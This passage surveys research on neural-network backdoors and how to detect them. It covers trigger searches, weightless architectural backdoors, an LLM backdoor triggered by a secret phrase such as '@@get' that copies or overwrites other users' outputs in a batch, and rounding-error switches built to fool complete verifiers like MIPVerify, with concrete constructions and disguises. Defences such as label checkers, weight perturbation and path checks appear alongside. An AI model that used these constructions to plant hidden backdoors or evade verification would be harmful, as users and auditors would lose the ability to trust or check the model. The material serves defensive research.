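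Wurm also offers an explanation for false triggers. Many searches let a pixel take any value between 0 and 1, even if the real trigger can use only certain values. Wurm constructs a network in which neither 0 nor 1 triggers the target label, but 0.5 does. The example is less worrying for ordinary images, which have 256 levels per pixel, because 127/255 also triggers the target label in this network and an attacker could use that value.

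### Searching without a proof

Heuristic searches give up the guarantee but can handle more kinds of trigger. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who receives a model and a few clean images, and who can run the model but cannot see its weights or compute gradients.

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger using simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger of a chosen type, such as a patch, and repeatedly makes a random change to its pixels, position or shape. It keeps changes that make the trigger more effective. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger, it also keeps changes that make it less effective, often at first and less often as the search continues. DeBackdoor judges triggers by a continuous score rather than by the success rate alone, because a slightly better trigger usually changes no labels. The score also rises when a trigger brings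 images closer to the target label. In one comparison, the score's correlation with the true success rate was 0.9998.

The same search also works for triggers that use blended patterns, image filters or warping, and for backdoors that send each class to a different wrong label. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across the attacks, models and datasets they tried. They count any highly effective trigger as a vulnerability, whether or not somebody planted it, so patches like the two in the clean tanh network would also raise an alarm.

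A developer can use DeBackdoor on a large model, where the bounds of Pham and Sun would be too loose to be useful. But if the search finds nothing, a trigger of the chosen type may still exist. Simulated annealing is certain to find the best trigger only in the limit of an unlimited search, and it relies on partial successes for guidance. It gets no such guidance if a backdoor responds only when every pixel of a long code is correct, because a nearly correct trigger then scores no better than a random one.

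## Proving that one user's output ignores another user's input

A server usually collects requests from several users into a batch and runs the model on all of them at once, because this makes better use of the hardware. Each user's output should depend only on that user's own request, so it should be insensitive to every other entry in the batch, with a tolerance of zero.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can edit a model's design can break the isolation between users in the same batch by adding a handful of operations. It also presents a tool that can prove that one user's input doesn't affect another user's output in a given model.

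### Backdoors in the architecture

A model consists of weights, which training adjusts, and a computation graph, which specifies the operations and the inputs to each. An architectural backdoor is in the graph. Retraining changes only the weights, so the retraining step of Fine-Pruning, for example, would not remove such a backdoor.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built the first architectural backdoor, for image classifiers. They added a branch with no trainable weights that runs from the image directly to a late layer. For each 3 × 3 region, the branch multiplies a number that is large if the region contains white pixels by one that is large if it contains black pixels. The product is large only where white and black pixels occur close together, as in a small checkerboard. The branch adds this product to the network's internal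 values, and when the product is large, it outweighs them.

To test whether the backdoor survives retraining, they trained one classifier with this branch and two with backdoors in the weights, then reset all the weights and retrained each network on photographs of celebrities. The backdoors in the weights disappeared. The network with the branch still fell to chance accuracy when a checkerboard was present, and in one example it labelled every face as Will Smith. However, the attacker could not choose which wrong label the network gave.

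*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build logic gates from operations without weights. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)) is 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate, and any logical function can be built from NAND gates, including a detector for any chosen trigger. Such a detector outputs exactly zero on ordinary data, so it has no effect on training. When trained with the same random seed, networks with and without the backdoor ended up with identical weights. In a user study, developers identified the suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases.

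### Reading and changing another user's answer

Küchler and colleagues put architectural backdoors into language models. The attacker starts a prompt with a secret phrase such as "@@get". The backdoor adds up some of the numbers that the first attention layer computes for that phrase and compares the total with a stored constant, 27.06 in their example. If the two differ by no more than 0.01, one of three attacks begins:

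- Get copies the victim's output to the attacker's place in the batch.
- Set replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
- Steer shifts the model's internal values for the victim's request towards some behaviour, such as refusing to answer.

Get and Set always work once triggered, because they just copy data. Get reveals only the victim's answer, but steering can make the model repeat the victim's prompt in that answer. In tests on three language models, steering at the best layer did this in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack.

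Get and Set together add 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests won't contain the secret phrase. The attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, so the method suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on one person. Unlike the checkerboard detector, this one depends on trained weights. Retraining the first layer would probably change the total and stop the phrase from activating the backdoor, but the copying operations would remain in the graph.

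### Following labels through the graph

Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker gives each entry in the batch its own label. It then goes through the graph one operation at a time and records which users' inputs could have influenced each value. Weights and other constants carry no label.

Each type of operation has a rule for passing on labels. A ReLU keeps the labels of its input, and an addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds. In a matrix multiplication, each result gets the labels of all the values that contribute to it. Operations that only rearrange values rearrange the labels in the same way. Operations that select or overwrite entries need more careful rules, because a user's input may determine which entry the operation selects. Finally, the checker compares the labels on each output with the expected ones. User 1's output, for example, may carry only label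 1.

In this example, a batch contains one number from each of two users, x1 and x2, and a graph has three operations. The table shows an isolated version and a leaking version of the graph, which differ only in the second operation.

| Operation | Isolated graph | Labels | Leaking graph | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare | t = 1 if x1 = 7, otherwise 0 | 1 | t = 1 if x1 = 7, otherwise 0 | 1 |
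| 2. Select | v = x1 if t = 0; v = 0 if t = 1 | 1 | v = x1 if t = 0; v = x2 if t = 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3. Write v as user 1's output | v for user 1, x2 for user 2 | 1 for user 1, 2 for user 2 | v for user 1, x2 for user 2 | 1 and 2 for user 1, 2 for user 2 |

If x1 = 4 and x2 = 9, both graphs return 4 to user 1 and 9 to user 2. If x1 changes to 7, the isolated graph returns 0 to user 1, but the leaking graph returns user 2's input, 9. A test can reveal the leak only if it sets x1 to 7. The checker can detect it without being given the trigger, because it allows t to be either 0 or 1 and gives v the labels of both possible sources. User 1's output then carries label 2, and the checker rejects the graph.

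In a large batch, storing every combination of labels would take a lot of memory, so the checker numbers the users and stores only the smallest and largest label for each value. User 3's input starts with the pair (3, 3) and user 5's with (5, 5). Adding the inputs gives (3, 5), and the unequal numbers show that the result mixes data from different users. The pair doesn't show whether user 4 also contributed, but the checker would reject the output either way. Further operations can't make the two numbers equal again, since combining labels never raises the smallest or lowers the largest. The checker also rejects a model that always swaps two users' answers, because each of those outputs has the other user's label.

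### What the checker found in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from a community collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It proved for 361 of them that one user's input cannot affect another user's output, and it found leaks in 269. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050. The checker could reach a verdict only if a file processed requests in batches, had fixed sizes for all its internal arrays, and used only operations the checker had rules for. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes each.

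All 269 leaks came from the same standard operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear, and were apparently accidental. This operation reduces the resources a model needs to run by rounding its internal values to 256 evenly spaced levels. It sets the spacing from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data affects how it rounds another's. Suppose user 1's values range from 0 to 1 and include 0.2. On their own, their spacing is 1/255, and 0.2 is exactly 51 steps. If user 2's values go up to 10, the spacing becomes 10/255. Now 0.2 is 5.1 steps, which rounds to 5, so the stored value becomes about 0.196.

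Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) then used leaks of this kind to recover other users' text from three small language models. The attacker shares a batch with one victim and sees the probability of the model's top choice for the attacker's next token. The attacker then runs a copy of the model, trying candidates for the victim's token until the probability matches. In the runs that finished within four hours, this recovered at least 99.6% of tokens. For two general-purpose models, 96 and 88 of 100 runs finished, but for a model trained on children's stories, only 12 of 100 did when the victim's text came from Wikipedia.

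An attack on a commercial service would be harder. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to one such service 20 times, the probabilities varied from run to run, which could hide the signal. Setting the spacing separately for each token removes the leak, and many serving programs already do this.

The checker's proofs apply only to the input sizes it analysed. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only for prompts of a particular length, so Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every version of a model that a company deploys. The checker also can't yet handle models whose array sizes depend on the data.

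### Labels compared with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation can't distinguish the two example graphs. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 10, v has the interval [0, 10] in each graph, and so does every output. A constancy scan wouldn't list the switch t either, because t changes when x1 is 7. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested using interval bounds to find components whose outputs always stay within constant bounds. That would flag t, which is always between 0 and 1, but also every sigmoid neuron, whose output has the same range.

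Labels don't involve numerical ranges, so they can't become looser from layer to layer as intervals do. Products in attention layers are difficult for bounding methods, but the checker only has to combine two sets of labels. It can therefore analyse whole language models for all possible input values, whereas exact methods struggle with a few thousand neurons.

The disadvantage is that labels record whether a value enters a calculation but not whether it affects the result. The expression x1 + (x2 − x2) equals x1 for finite numbers, but it carries both labels, so the checker would reject a model that returned it to user 1. Unlike interval bounds, labels don't become more precise when the domain is split into smaller pieces.

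Some apparent cancellations do leak information because of rounding. The expression (x1 + x2) − x2 should also equal x1, but in 64-bit floating point it gives 0 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 2^53. User 1 therefore learns something about x2, so the checker is right to reject the expression. Rounding can't introduce another user's data into a calculation that uses only user 1's data.

Labels also can't show whether a dependency is malicious or part of a useful design. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Some of these models limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch, which saves memory and computation but lets one user's tokens take places that another user's tokens need. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, added such a limit to Mixtral, an open model that doesn't normally have one.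 They filled the rest of the batch with text chosen to use up an expert's places, and the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" changed from 2 to 1.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker can use the same competition to test guesses about a victim's prompt. The attacker fills all but one of an expert's places, so that a correctly guessed token ties with the victim's token for the last place. Changing the order of the batch then changes which token gets that place, which affects the attacker's own output. A label check would correctly reject such a model, but someone would still have to decide whether to remove the limit on places or stop batching different users' requests together.

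Labels are of little help against backdoors that affect only the attacker's own request, because every output has to depend on its own input. The isolated graph in the example passes the check even though entering 7 changes user 1's output to 0, which could itself be a backdoor. The checkerboard backdoor would pass for the same reason. Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. But Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, point out that connections that skip layers are common and usually harmless. They also describe a commercial scanner that reported architectural backdoors in public models, and note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches.

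Batch isolation is easier to check because the rule is known in advance, as it is for a processor entering privileged mode. An analyst therefore doesn't have to judge whether a particular path looks suspicious.

### Leaks outside the graph

The checker relies on the software around the model to form batches correctly and run the graph as written. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to make it use the first user's stored attention data for everyone. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" The model's graph had not changed, so it would still have passed the check.

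Even without such an exploit, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) found that valid requests can corrupt the answers to other requests that a server is processing at the same time.

Shi and colleagues therefore track ownership while the model is running. Their system, GIFT, records which user owns each section of the graphics processor's memory. A small trusted program checks each operation before it starts and blocks any that would mix data from different users. With GIFT, the number of requests served fell by at most about 4%, or up to 10.7% in a version that also protects data from the cloud provider. Developers still have to write some of the rules by hand. If the code for an operation isn't available, they must infer its rule from test runs, which may miss a dependency that appears only on rare inputs.

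## A backdoor switch that a complete verifier judged to be constant

Unlike a label checker, a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) calculates with a model's weights, so rounding can make its verdict wrong. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor. The neuron that activates the backdoor outputs 1 when the trigger is present, but a verifier that is complete in theory treated its output as always 0 and certified the network as if the backdoor weren't there.

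Zombori and colleagues targeted MIPVerify, which measures how easily small changes to an image can fool a classifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced the tool, which could analyse networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, far more than earlier complete verifiers could. Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in verifiers, and Zombori and colleagues used such an error to build a switch.

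### A switch made from a rounding error

The simplest version of the network has one input x between 0 and 1 and uses a very large number w, for example 10^17. Its main neurons are:

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(1 − 3 × A)

K = 1

C = ReLU(w × B − w × K + 1)

K is a neuron with a bias of 1 whose only input is always zero. If x is 0.5 or less, A is 0 and B is 1, so C, the switch, outputs w − w + 1 = 1. If x is 0.6, A is 0.1 and B is 0.7, so the pre-activation of C is about −3 × 10^16 and C outputs 0. The network has two outputs, C and ReLU(1 − 2 × C), and the larger one determines the class. The network therefore assigns inputs up to 0.5 to one class and larger inputs to the other.

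With w above 2^53, the result depends on the order of addition, because 64-bit rounding can lose the 1. The deployed network adds the bias last and gets 1, but a program that adds the 1 before subtracting w can get 0. The attacker can ensure that the deployed network adds the bias last, because whoever submits a network for verification usually also controls how it runs.

A MILP solver rearranges its calculations using many heuristics, which are often secret in commercial solvers. It could lose the 1, for example, by combining the constants first. The constant part of C is 1 − w, which rounds to −w, leaving ReLU(w × B − w). Since B never exceeds 1, the solver would then find that C is always 0.

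Most rounding-based attacks on verifiers push an output slightly across a decision boundary. But here, the deployed network and the solver's model of it differ completely for every x up to 0.5.

### How MIPVerify removes neurons

Before solving the main problem, MIPVerify tries to identify which ReLUs are stable. It bounds each pre-activation with interval arithmetic, then linear programming if necessary, and finally MILP with a time limit. It keeps the lowest upper bound found so far. As soon as this bound is zero or less, it stops tightening the bound and replaces the ReLU with the constant 0, so the solver needs one fewer yes/no variable.

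This preparation takes most of the computing time and usually leaves the main problem easy to solve. For the MNIST network that Zombori and colleagues later attacked, Tjeng and colleagues report an average of 3.44 seconds per image for finding the bounds and 0.08 seconds for solving the main problem. For more than 95% of the images, the solver didn't have to split the problem into cases. Skipping the interval step and starting with linear programming more than doubled the time needed for the bounds.

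Interval bound propagation (IBP) for the small network is easy to do by hand:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| B | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| K | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| C | [1 − w, 1] | [0, 1] |

IBP gives an upper bound of 1 for C, so it doesn't prove that C is constant. Linear programming and MILP would also give 1 in exact arithmetic, because C can reach 1. They can't tighten the bound, but each adds a calculation in which rounding error could make it wrong.

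If linear programming loses the 1, for instance, it returns an upper bound of 0. MIPVerify keeps the smaller of 1 and 0, which would be right if both bounds were valid. It then replaces C with 0 and never reaches the MILP step. MIPVerify's *Core Operations* documentation describes a safeguard that raises an error if the solver's optimum is worse than the interval bound. The safeguard doesn't catch this mistake, because the false bound of 0 is tighter than the interval bound of 1.

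IBP keeps C only if the program that computes the intervals handles rounding properly. Suppose the program represents each interval by its centre and radius, in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The centre for C is −w/2 + 1, which rounds to −w/2, and the radius is w/2. Their sum is 0, so this program also concludes that C is always off. With outward rounding, the program would round the centre up to the next number it can store, −w/2 + 8, and get an upper bound of 8. This bound is too high, but it correctly allows for C switching on.

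To test the attack, Zombori and colleagues replaced the −3 in neuron B with 500 random values between −15 and −2, which control how steeply B falls. They combined each value with 17 values of w, from 2^54 to 2^70, and with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). For each combination, they used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a different class from x = 0.75. Every input up to 0.5 does, but MIPVerify returned "no" in all 8,500 cases with each solver.

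### A backdoor in a digit classifier

The same switch can control a backdoor in a useful network. Zombori and colleagues added it to a convolutional MNIST classifier whose developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The trigger is a value above 0.05 in the top-left pixel, p. This pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never activates the backdoor. Only the neurons before the switch had to change:

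A = ReLU(1 − 20 × p)

B = ReLU(1 − 2 × A)

When p is 0, A is 1 and B is 0, so C is off. When p is 0.06, A is 0 and B is 1, so C outputs 1.

When C is on, the network raises each predicted digit by one, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The network adds 1,000 to each of its ten scores to make them all positive, then makes two copies of them, one in the original order and one shifted by one place. Subtracting 2,000 from every score in a copy makes them all negative, so the ReLUs set them to zero. C suppresses the original copy this way when it is on, and a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − 2 × C) suppresses the shifted copy when C is off. The final layer adds the two copies.

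If MIPVerify fixes C at 0, the neuron that suppresses the shifted copy is always 1, and the ten shifted scores are always 0. This wrong constant removes the backdoor from the verifier's model, leaving the original classifier.

The results match this explanation. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38% for the backdoored network, meaning the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most 0.1 per pixel. Tjeng and colleagues had found the same figure for the original network. The true figure for the backdoored network is 100%, because raising the top-left pixel to 0.06 makes it misclassify every image that the original classified correctly.

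Ordinary searches for adversarial images did better than the complete verifier, even though a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists. A search that follows the network's gradient succeeded on more than 30% of the images. One that starts from a random image succeeded on more than 90%, because a random image will usually have a top-left pixel above 0.05.

Zombori and colleagues then changed the trigger to a 3 × 3 area in which about half the pixels must be below 0.05 and the others above it. Both searches now succeeded on less than 3% of images, the same as for the original network. If four of the nine pixels must be below 0.05, only about 1 in 200,000 random images contains the trigger.

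### Other verifiers

Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers, with default settings and only the changes needed to run them.

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | not able to analyse it |
| Neurify | wrong if x could change by more than about 0.85 | wrongly "safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | wrong after a small change to the network | wrongly "safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for the rest |
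| RefinePoly | not tested | wrongly "safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided for the rest |

ReluVal was the only verifier that gave no wrong answers. It uses no linear programming solver and rounds its intervals outward. This result supports the idea that careful interval methods don't mistake the switch for a constant, but the evidence comes only from the small network. Zombori and colleagues also found that ReluVal rounds outward by a fixed amount and doesn't fully account for errors in its symbolic expressions, so they expect that an attack designed for it would work.

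Neurify, its faster successor, adds linear programming. Neurify's result for the MNIST network may be partly due to a programming error, because some of its bounds were infinite or not valid numbers.

RefinePoly combines MILP with DeepPoly, whose designers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. RefinePoly proved 928 of the 980 images safe for the original classifier. Adding the backdoor reduced this to 33, and all 33 proofs were wrong. A user who knew the original result would notice the drop, but an outside supplier would deliver only the backdoored version.

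### What a constancy scan would have found

A weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, and so is a neuron whose input is always zero. Zombori and colleagues therefore designed a disguised version. They spread each large weight w over 20 or 50 extra layers, so that the smaller weights along the path multiply to w. For w = 2^54, the weights average about 6.5 with 20 extra layers and 2.1 with 50. They supplied the constant zero with an added neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2).

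When w was above 2^54, the disguised networks fooled MIPVerify in every test with all three solvers. When w was 2^54, they fooled it in 92% to 99% of tests, depending on the steepness and the number of layers.

A correct constancy scan would list some of the neurons around the switch C, but not C itself, because C is not constant. ReLU(x − 2) has a pre-activation between −2 and −1, so IBP immediately proves that it always outputs 0. The next neuron receives only this zero and has a bias of 1, so it always outputs 1. A chain of neurons follows, one in each extra layer, that receive only constants. The scan would therefore find more than 20 constant neurons in one version and more than 50 in the other. If the scan rounds outward, each multiplication slightly widens these neurons' intervals, so the scan has to infer that they are constant from their constant inputs.

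The dead neuron at the start of the chain wouldn't be strong evidence of a backdoor, because dead neurons are common in many ordinary networks. Locally inactive neurons are even more common. In the original MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues proved that on average about 3,130 of the 4,804 ReLUs are off for every image within 0.1 per pixel of a test image, so one more would be hard to notice.

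The rest of the chain is much stranger because its neurons have constant outputs that grow from 1 to roughly 10^16, while constant neurons in ordinary ReLU networks are mostly stuck at zero. A scan that reports the value of each constant neuron would give an analyst a good reason to follow the chain, which leads directly to C.

Removing the constant neurons by lossless compression could disable the backdoor. Deleting K from the small network changes the bias of C from 1 to 1 − w. The compression would be lossless in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds 1 − w to −w, so C can never switch on.

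However, an attacker could avoid constant neurons. In the MNIST backdoor, they could replace K with a neuron that computes ReLU(1 + A). When the trigger is present, A is 0, so the new neuron outputs 1 and C still computes w − w + 1. Without the trigger, the new neuron outputs more than 1 and B is smaller than 1, so C stays off. The new neuron varies with the input, so a constancy scan would not list it.

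An attacker could also avoid the huge values by dividing everything by w. The switch would then compute something like 1 − 1 + 2^−54, and later layers would amplify the result. Zombori and colleagues didn't test either variant, but the solver would have to evaluate the same kind of sum.

An exact scan with an unreliable solver can also list C itself as constant. Running the network on a few inputs from the whole domain takes little compute and helps catch this error. In the small network, C has different values at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, so it is not constant, whatever the solver reports. This test works only if one of the inputs contains the trigger and the test adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network. It would probably miss the 3 × 3 trigger.

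### Changing the weights very slightly

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight and bias by a tiny random percentage before verification. Trained networks tolerate such changes well, but the switch relies on two huge numbers cancelling exactly.

For example, suppose w is 10^17 and the random changes increase the positive weight by 3 parts in 10 billion and the negative one by 1 part in 10 billion. When B and K are both 1, the two terms now differ by 20 million, and the pre-activation of C is 20,000,001. C is clearly positive even if the solver loses the 1, so the verifier can now detect the backdoor, which still works.

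If the two changes are swapped, the pre-activation is −19,999,999. C is then always off, so the backdoor no longer works in the changed copy. The verifier correctly finds no backdoor there, although the original network still has one. Because the random changes are symmetric and far larger than the 1, each draw has about a 50% chance of keeping the backdoor active and exposing it to the verifier.

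A user can repeat the test with new random changes. The probability that ten sets of changes all turn the backdoor off is about 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, the user can verify and deploy the same changed copy. If the changes have disabled the backdoor, the certificate is valid for the deployed network.

The table shows how the size of the changes affected the MNIST network. The accuracy figures are averages over ten changed copies. For the last column, Zombori and colleagues chose a copy in which the switch still worked.

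| Largest relative change | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with backdoor | Images for which MIPVerify revealed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 98.11% | 37.44% | not tested |
| 10^−3 | 98.10% | 97.25% | 75.85% |
| 10^−6 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 91.03% |
| 10^−9 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.3% |

Even the lowest detection rate is far above the 4.38% adversarial error that MIPVerify previously reported. The original network's adversarial error stayed at 4.37% or 4.38% for all three sizes of change, so the defence caused no false alarms on that network. For the small networks, both plain and disguised, MIPVerify with Gurobi was correct whenever the switch still worked.

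The backdoor also made the classifier much more fragile. Changes of up to 1% had no effect on the original network's accuracy but reduced the backdoored network's to 37.44%. This is probably because the backdoor adds 1,000 to every score, and 1% of 1,000 is 10, which is enough to change which score is highest. An analyst might therefore notice something wrong without a verifier, though an attacker could probably find a less fragile way to switch between labels.

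The changes have to be large enough to outweigh the 1. If w is just above 2^53, a relative change of 10^−9 is about nine million. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the same rounding error occurs just above 2^24, or about 17 million, and 10^−9 of that is only 0.017. A user would need a larger relative change, such as 10^−4, which is about 1,700.

Zombori and colleagues offer this defence only against their own attack, and they expect other numerical attacks to be possible. Giving the verifier more digits of precision is not a general solution either. It would keep the 1 in this network, but an attacker could design another network that relies on a rounding error in deployment, and the more precise verifier would miss that error. The deployment machine's arithmetic can then act as the backdoor's trigger.

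### Rounding in newer verifiers

Verifiers still return wrong verdicts because of rounding. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested several current verifiers on nine networks from a 2025 competition, with a limit of five minutes each. They turned off the tools' built-in counterexample searches, which can find a violation before the proof method produces a wrong result. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT then each certified two networks that have counterexamples.

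Tsao and Talbot also compared Gurobi with an interval solver on a system of six equations. For three of the six unknowns, Gurobi's answer fell outside the interval solver's guaranteed range in the fourteenth decimal place. Such an error is harmless in most networks, but the switch multiplies an error in neuron B by 10^17, so an error of 10^−14 becomes 1,000.

Verifiers that round outward avoid these errors but often run out of time. PyRAT's version for ordinary processors rounds outward, and it settled one of the nine networks. Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of processor and settled two, both correctly.

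Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, which is part of the difficulty. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, used six ordinary networks to compare interval methods that account for rounding. With input intervals 0.02 wide, the output intervals averaged about 210 wide with plain interval arithmetic and 0.41 with symbolic expressions. The symbolic method took about a tenth of a second or less per evaluation, so a constancy scan can account for rounding without relying on plain interval arithmetic.

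Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations and their order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how general-purpose software verifiers performed on 912 such problems. CBMC, in its best setting, gave the most correct answers, 375, but also gave 69 wrong ones. ESBMC, in its best setting, gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

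## Backdoor neurons that receive no input at all

The switch that fooled MIPVerify turns on only when the right pixels appear in the image. Szász and colleagues later built switches that take no input from the image. Each one adds fixed numbers, and the total depends only on the arithmetic precision or the order of addition. In exact arithmetic, such a neuron is constant over any input domain. A constancy scan should therefore find it, but would not necessarily find a switch activated by an input trigger.

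### Sound in theory and sound in practice

Szász and colleagues distinguish two guarantees a verifier can give. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself uses floating-point arithmetic. A practically sound verifier computes bounds that contain whatever the deployed network outputs, including its rounding errors. Szász and colleagues say that no leading verifier they know of gives the second guarantee.

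The second guarantee is difficult because the deployed output depends on the hardware, software, number format and order of operations used in deployment. On an NVIDIA graphics processor, specialised circuits multiply small blocks of numbers and add the products in an order that software cannot change, but software decides how to combine the block totals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes two ways to combine them. In one, fixed rules choose the order from the array sizes, number format and library version, so the same setup always gives the same result. In the other, parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order the chip schedules them, so two runs on the same machine can differ.

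Even with outward rounding, interval bound propagation (IBP) can miss a deployed value, because the machine may add the numbers in a different order from the verifier. Changing the verifier's order doesn't help. With three or more numbers, any order must begin by adding some pair, and an attacker who knows the order can put two ones in that pair, 2^53 somewhere else, and zeros in any remaining places. All the verifier's additions are then exact, so outward rounding doesn't widen its interval, which has zero width at 2^53 + 2. A machine that adds the ones to 2^53 separately gets 2^53, which is outside that interval.

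Trying every order of addition is not practical either. There are three ways to add three numbers, 15 ways to add four, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A neuron that reads a whole MNIST image adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

### Detecting the machine

The precision detector computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds down to 2^24, so the result is 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum is exact, so the result is 1. A ReLU leaves either value unchanged, so later layers receive a 0 or 1 that indicates the machine's precision.

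The three order detectors, Order1, Order2 and Order3, rely on the same kind of rounding but respond to the order of addition. Order3 has an exact value of 512. Adding 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53 gives the same behaviour. If the machine adds the ones first, it gets 512. If it starts from 2^53 and adds the ones individually, each one is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If it adds 2^53 after the first 256 ones, it keeps those and loses the rest, so the result is 256. Such a sum can therefore distinguish many orders.

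Szász and colleagues used these detectors to control a digit classifier, with a switching mechanism like the one Zombori and colleagues added to theirs. With the backdoor off, the classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly. With it on, accuracy was 0.11%, or 11 of the 10,000 images. Random guessing would get about 1,000 right, so the network was still recognising the digits and then giving the wrong label.

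Every verifier tested caught Order1, some caught Order2, and none caught Order3 or the precision attack. An order detector is most dangerous when the verifier's own order of addition involves no rounding, because the verifier's bounds then don't show that another order would produce a different value.

The MIPVerify attack depended on an error in the verifier's calculation. Here the verifier may calculate correctly and prove a true statement about either the exact network or the network as it would run on the verifier's own machine.

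In this simple form, if the deployment machine activates the backdoor, it affects every image, so an ordinary accuracy test on that machine would show that almost every answer is wrong. The attack works only if the user does all the testing somewhere else, or if the environment changes after testing. The environment could change when a company moves a model to cheaper hardware, or updates a library to a version that adds numbers in a different order.

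### A constancy scan by hand

The following calculation is an illustration, not an experiment by Szász and colleagues. It applies IBP with outward rounding to the precision detector and to the sum of 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53.

Suppose some neurons in the first hidden layer have a weight of zero for every pixel and a bias of 1. Each pixel lies in [0, 1], which has a radius of 0.5, but multiplying by zero reduces the radius to 0, so these neurons get the interval [1, 1]. A neuron in the next layer acts as the precision detector by multiplying three of their outputs by 2^24, 1 and −2^24 and adding the products. A second neuron acts as the order detector by combining 514 such outputs in the same way.

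| Calculation | Precision detector | Order detector, ones first | Order detector, 2^53 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Interval in 64-bit arithmetic | [1, 1] | [512, 512] | [0, 1,024] |
| Interval in 32-bit arithmetic | [0, 2] | [0, 2^30] | [0, 2^39] |
| Path from the image | none | none | none |

In 64-bit arithmetic, with the ones first, the order detector has an interval of zero width, so a scan would list it as constant. Order3 itself gives [512, 512] in 64-bit arithmetic, so a scan would flag a neuron in a network that every robustness verifier passed. The robustness verifier goes wrong by taking 512 to be the deployed value, but the interval is still useful for the scan, which only checks whether the value depends on the image.

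The precision detector also has zero width in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, outward rounding turns 2^24 + 1 into [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2]. A scan that looks for zero width would miss the neuron. A robustness verifier using the same interval would do better, because [0, 2] contains both 0 and 1, so the verifier has to consider both states of the switch. With these detectors, rounding in the analysis tends to make the scan miss the neuron but help the verifier detect the danger, and an analysis without rounding has the opposite effect.

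A scan in 64-bit arithmetic would catch this precision detector but not one built from 2^53, for which it would compute the interval [0, 2]. Using exact fractions would solve the problem for any detector of this kind, but the arithmetic would be slower.

A simpler method is to check whether any path with non-zero weights leads from the image to the neuron. The check can follow labels through the network, as the Batch Isolation Checker of Küchler and colleagues does, but with one label for the whole image instead of one for each user. Labels do not pass through zero weights. The check finds both detectors, and because it never adds weights, neither numerical precision nor the order of addition can affect it.

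A path check can't replace IBP because it misses constant neurons that do receive input. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) always outputs 0 for inputs in [0, 1], even though both inputs have a path to it. Both methods need little enough compute to run together.

Once the path check has found the neurons with no path from the image, the analyst can test them without searching for a trigger. The analyst can compute their values without an image, using several number formats and orders of addition, and compare the results. An ordinary constant should change only in its last few digits, while the order detector's value jumps from 512 to 0.

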